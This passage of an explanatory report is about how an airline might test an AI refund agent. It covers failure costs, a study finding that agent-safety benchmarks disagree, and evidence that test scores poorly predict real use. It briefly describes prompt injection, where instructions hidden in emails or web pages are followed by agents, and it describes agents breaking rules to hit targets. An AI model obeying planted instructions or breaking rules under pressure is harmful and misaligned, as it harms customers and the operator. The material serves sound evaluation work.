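| 95,000 without pressure | 200 | 1.5% | about 1,400 | about $210,000 |

The ordinary conversations are the larger source of uncertainty, because there are so many of them and the airline has tested so few. Testing the agent on another thousand angry customers would hardly affect the decision. If the agent handled 3,000 ordinary requests without a failure, instead of the current 200, the second figure would fall to about $14,000.

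None of this accounts for a failure that costs far more than the average. An agent stuck in a loop might pay the same customer 1,000 times, and a low failure rate is not enough if a single failure could be ruinous. Capping what the agent can pay out in a day protects the airline better than any number of trials it could afford to run.

### Whether a published safety benchmark could replace the behaviour test

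Simulating 3,000 difficult customers takes time, and the airline may be tempted to pick whichever model is safest on a public benchmark. That would work if safety benchmarks agreed about which models are safe. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks to find out:

- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks at a user's request.
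- AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.
- ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target.

The results for five of the models show the pattern. Each figure is a rate of unsafe results, so lower is better.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
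| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of all the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

To measure agreement across all four benchmarks, the researchers used Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance. It ranks the models on each benchmark, adds up each model's ranks and measures how far the totals spread:

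W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If two benchmarks rank three models in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If the second benchmark reverses the order, every total is 4 and W is 0. Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks.

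Li and colleagues got W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time. They conclude that there is no evidence of agreement, and that a model's apparent safety depends heavily on which benchmark a reader picks.

One explanation is that the benchmarks measure different things. Refusing to help a criminal, ignoring a planted instruction and obeying rules under pressure to hit a target are separate properties, so benchmarks for them can rank models differently, just as marks in mathematics and French can rank pupils differently. The researchers accept this explanation. If it is right, the benchmarks don't contradict each other, and it is a mistake to expect any one of them to identify "the safest model".

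However, the study can't establish that the properties are unrelated. It used only four benchmarks, and W covers only the 11 models with complete results. With so little data, W would have had to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest amount of agreement. InjecAgent added almost no information about how the models differ, since 10 of the 11 tied with no failures and Grok failed one case in 50. Applying the usual correction for ties to the published scores gives a W of about 0.19, which is still below 0.25.

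The AgentDojo results are a bigger worry. Three leading models never fell for an injected instruction on InjecAgent and always did on AgentDojo, although both benchmarks test the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following every instruction, including planted ones, and note that four of AgentDojo's five workspaces rank the models similarly. But a scoring error would produce equally consistent rankings. The researchers calculated the failure rate as 1 minus the benchmark's "security" score, which is correct only if a high score means the model resisted the attack. If the AgentDojo scores were reversed, W would rise to about 0.56 and the agreement would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01). There is no direct proof of such an error, but it would be wise to check the direction of that column before relying on the headline result.

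The researchers' survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks gives the airline firmer reasons not to rely on a public one. Only 5 of the 40 run in containers or live environments instead of simpler sandboxes. Twenty-four measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that refuses every request could get the top score. Only 2 weight failures by severity, so most score an unnecessary notification the same as a large payment to the wrong account. Public benchmarks can still help the airline rule out a model that does badly on a relevant risk, such as prompt injection through customers' emails, but the airline needs its own scripts to choose between the remaining models.

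### Test scores compared with results in use

Even the airline's own tests predict what will happen in use only if real customers behave somewhat like the simulated ones. In a cautionary study from medicine, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. The participants had to name a relevant condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use one of three language models and the rest, a control group, to use whatever source they liked.

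| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Many left out important details when they described the problem, and some didn't follow a correct suggestion. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted these failures. The situations were invented and the models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may be different today. The result with simulated patients matters for the refund agent, because simulated customers may also explain themselves more clearly than real ones.

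The same model can do much better with different users. GPT-4o, one of the three models in that experiment, also powered a tool that checked clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. The clinicians knew what information mattered and could recognise a bad suggestion. Nobody could have predicted both outcomes from a test score for GPT-4o without users.

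Trials with working programmers also disagree with one another. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The tools were mainly built on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which could already fix about half or more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Three larger trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another company, included 4,867 developers in all. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26%, with a wide margin of error.

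The trials differ in who took part and what they measured. METR's developers had years of experience with their projects, and speed on a task is not the same as the number of tasks completed. The slowdown finding is also out of date. In early 2026 METR reported that follow-up data pointed towards a speed-up, but it could not measure the effect well because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still a useful finding, because it suggests that the airline should measure whether the agent saves time even if its staff say it does.

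Better models tend to be more useful when people's way of working stays the same. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali gave 300 professional translators access to one of 13 language models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators finished tasks about 12% faster and got higher marks for quality. Merali compared the models by computing power rather than test scores, but the two rise together closely enough that general benchmarks would probably have ranked the models similarly.

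Building a test from real requests also helps. WildBench (2024) has 1,024 tasks that Lin and colleagues selected from more than a million conversations between people and chatbots. An AI judge marks the answers using a checklist for each task. For the top models, one of its scores had a 0.98 correlation with ratings on Chatbot Arena, which come from visitors' votes. So a fixed set of real requests with an automated judge can predict what people prefer. This result doesn't show that such a test can predict whether the answers solved anyone's problem, since visitors vote before they act on what they read.

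The airline can check its own tests in the same way before it removes human approval. For a month, the agent could talk to real customers and propose refunds, while staff decide whether to pay them. If the agent got 95% on the refreshed sample but staff have to correct 12% of its proposals, real conversations contain some difficulty that the sample lacks. Staff should decide at least some cases before they see the agent's proposal, because people asked to approve a plausible figure tend to approve it.
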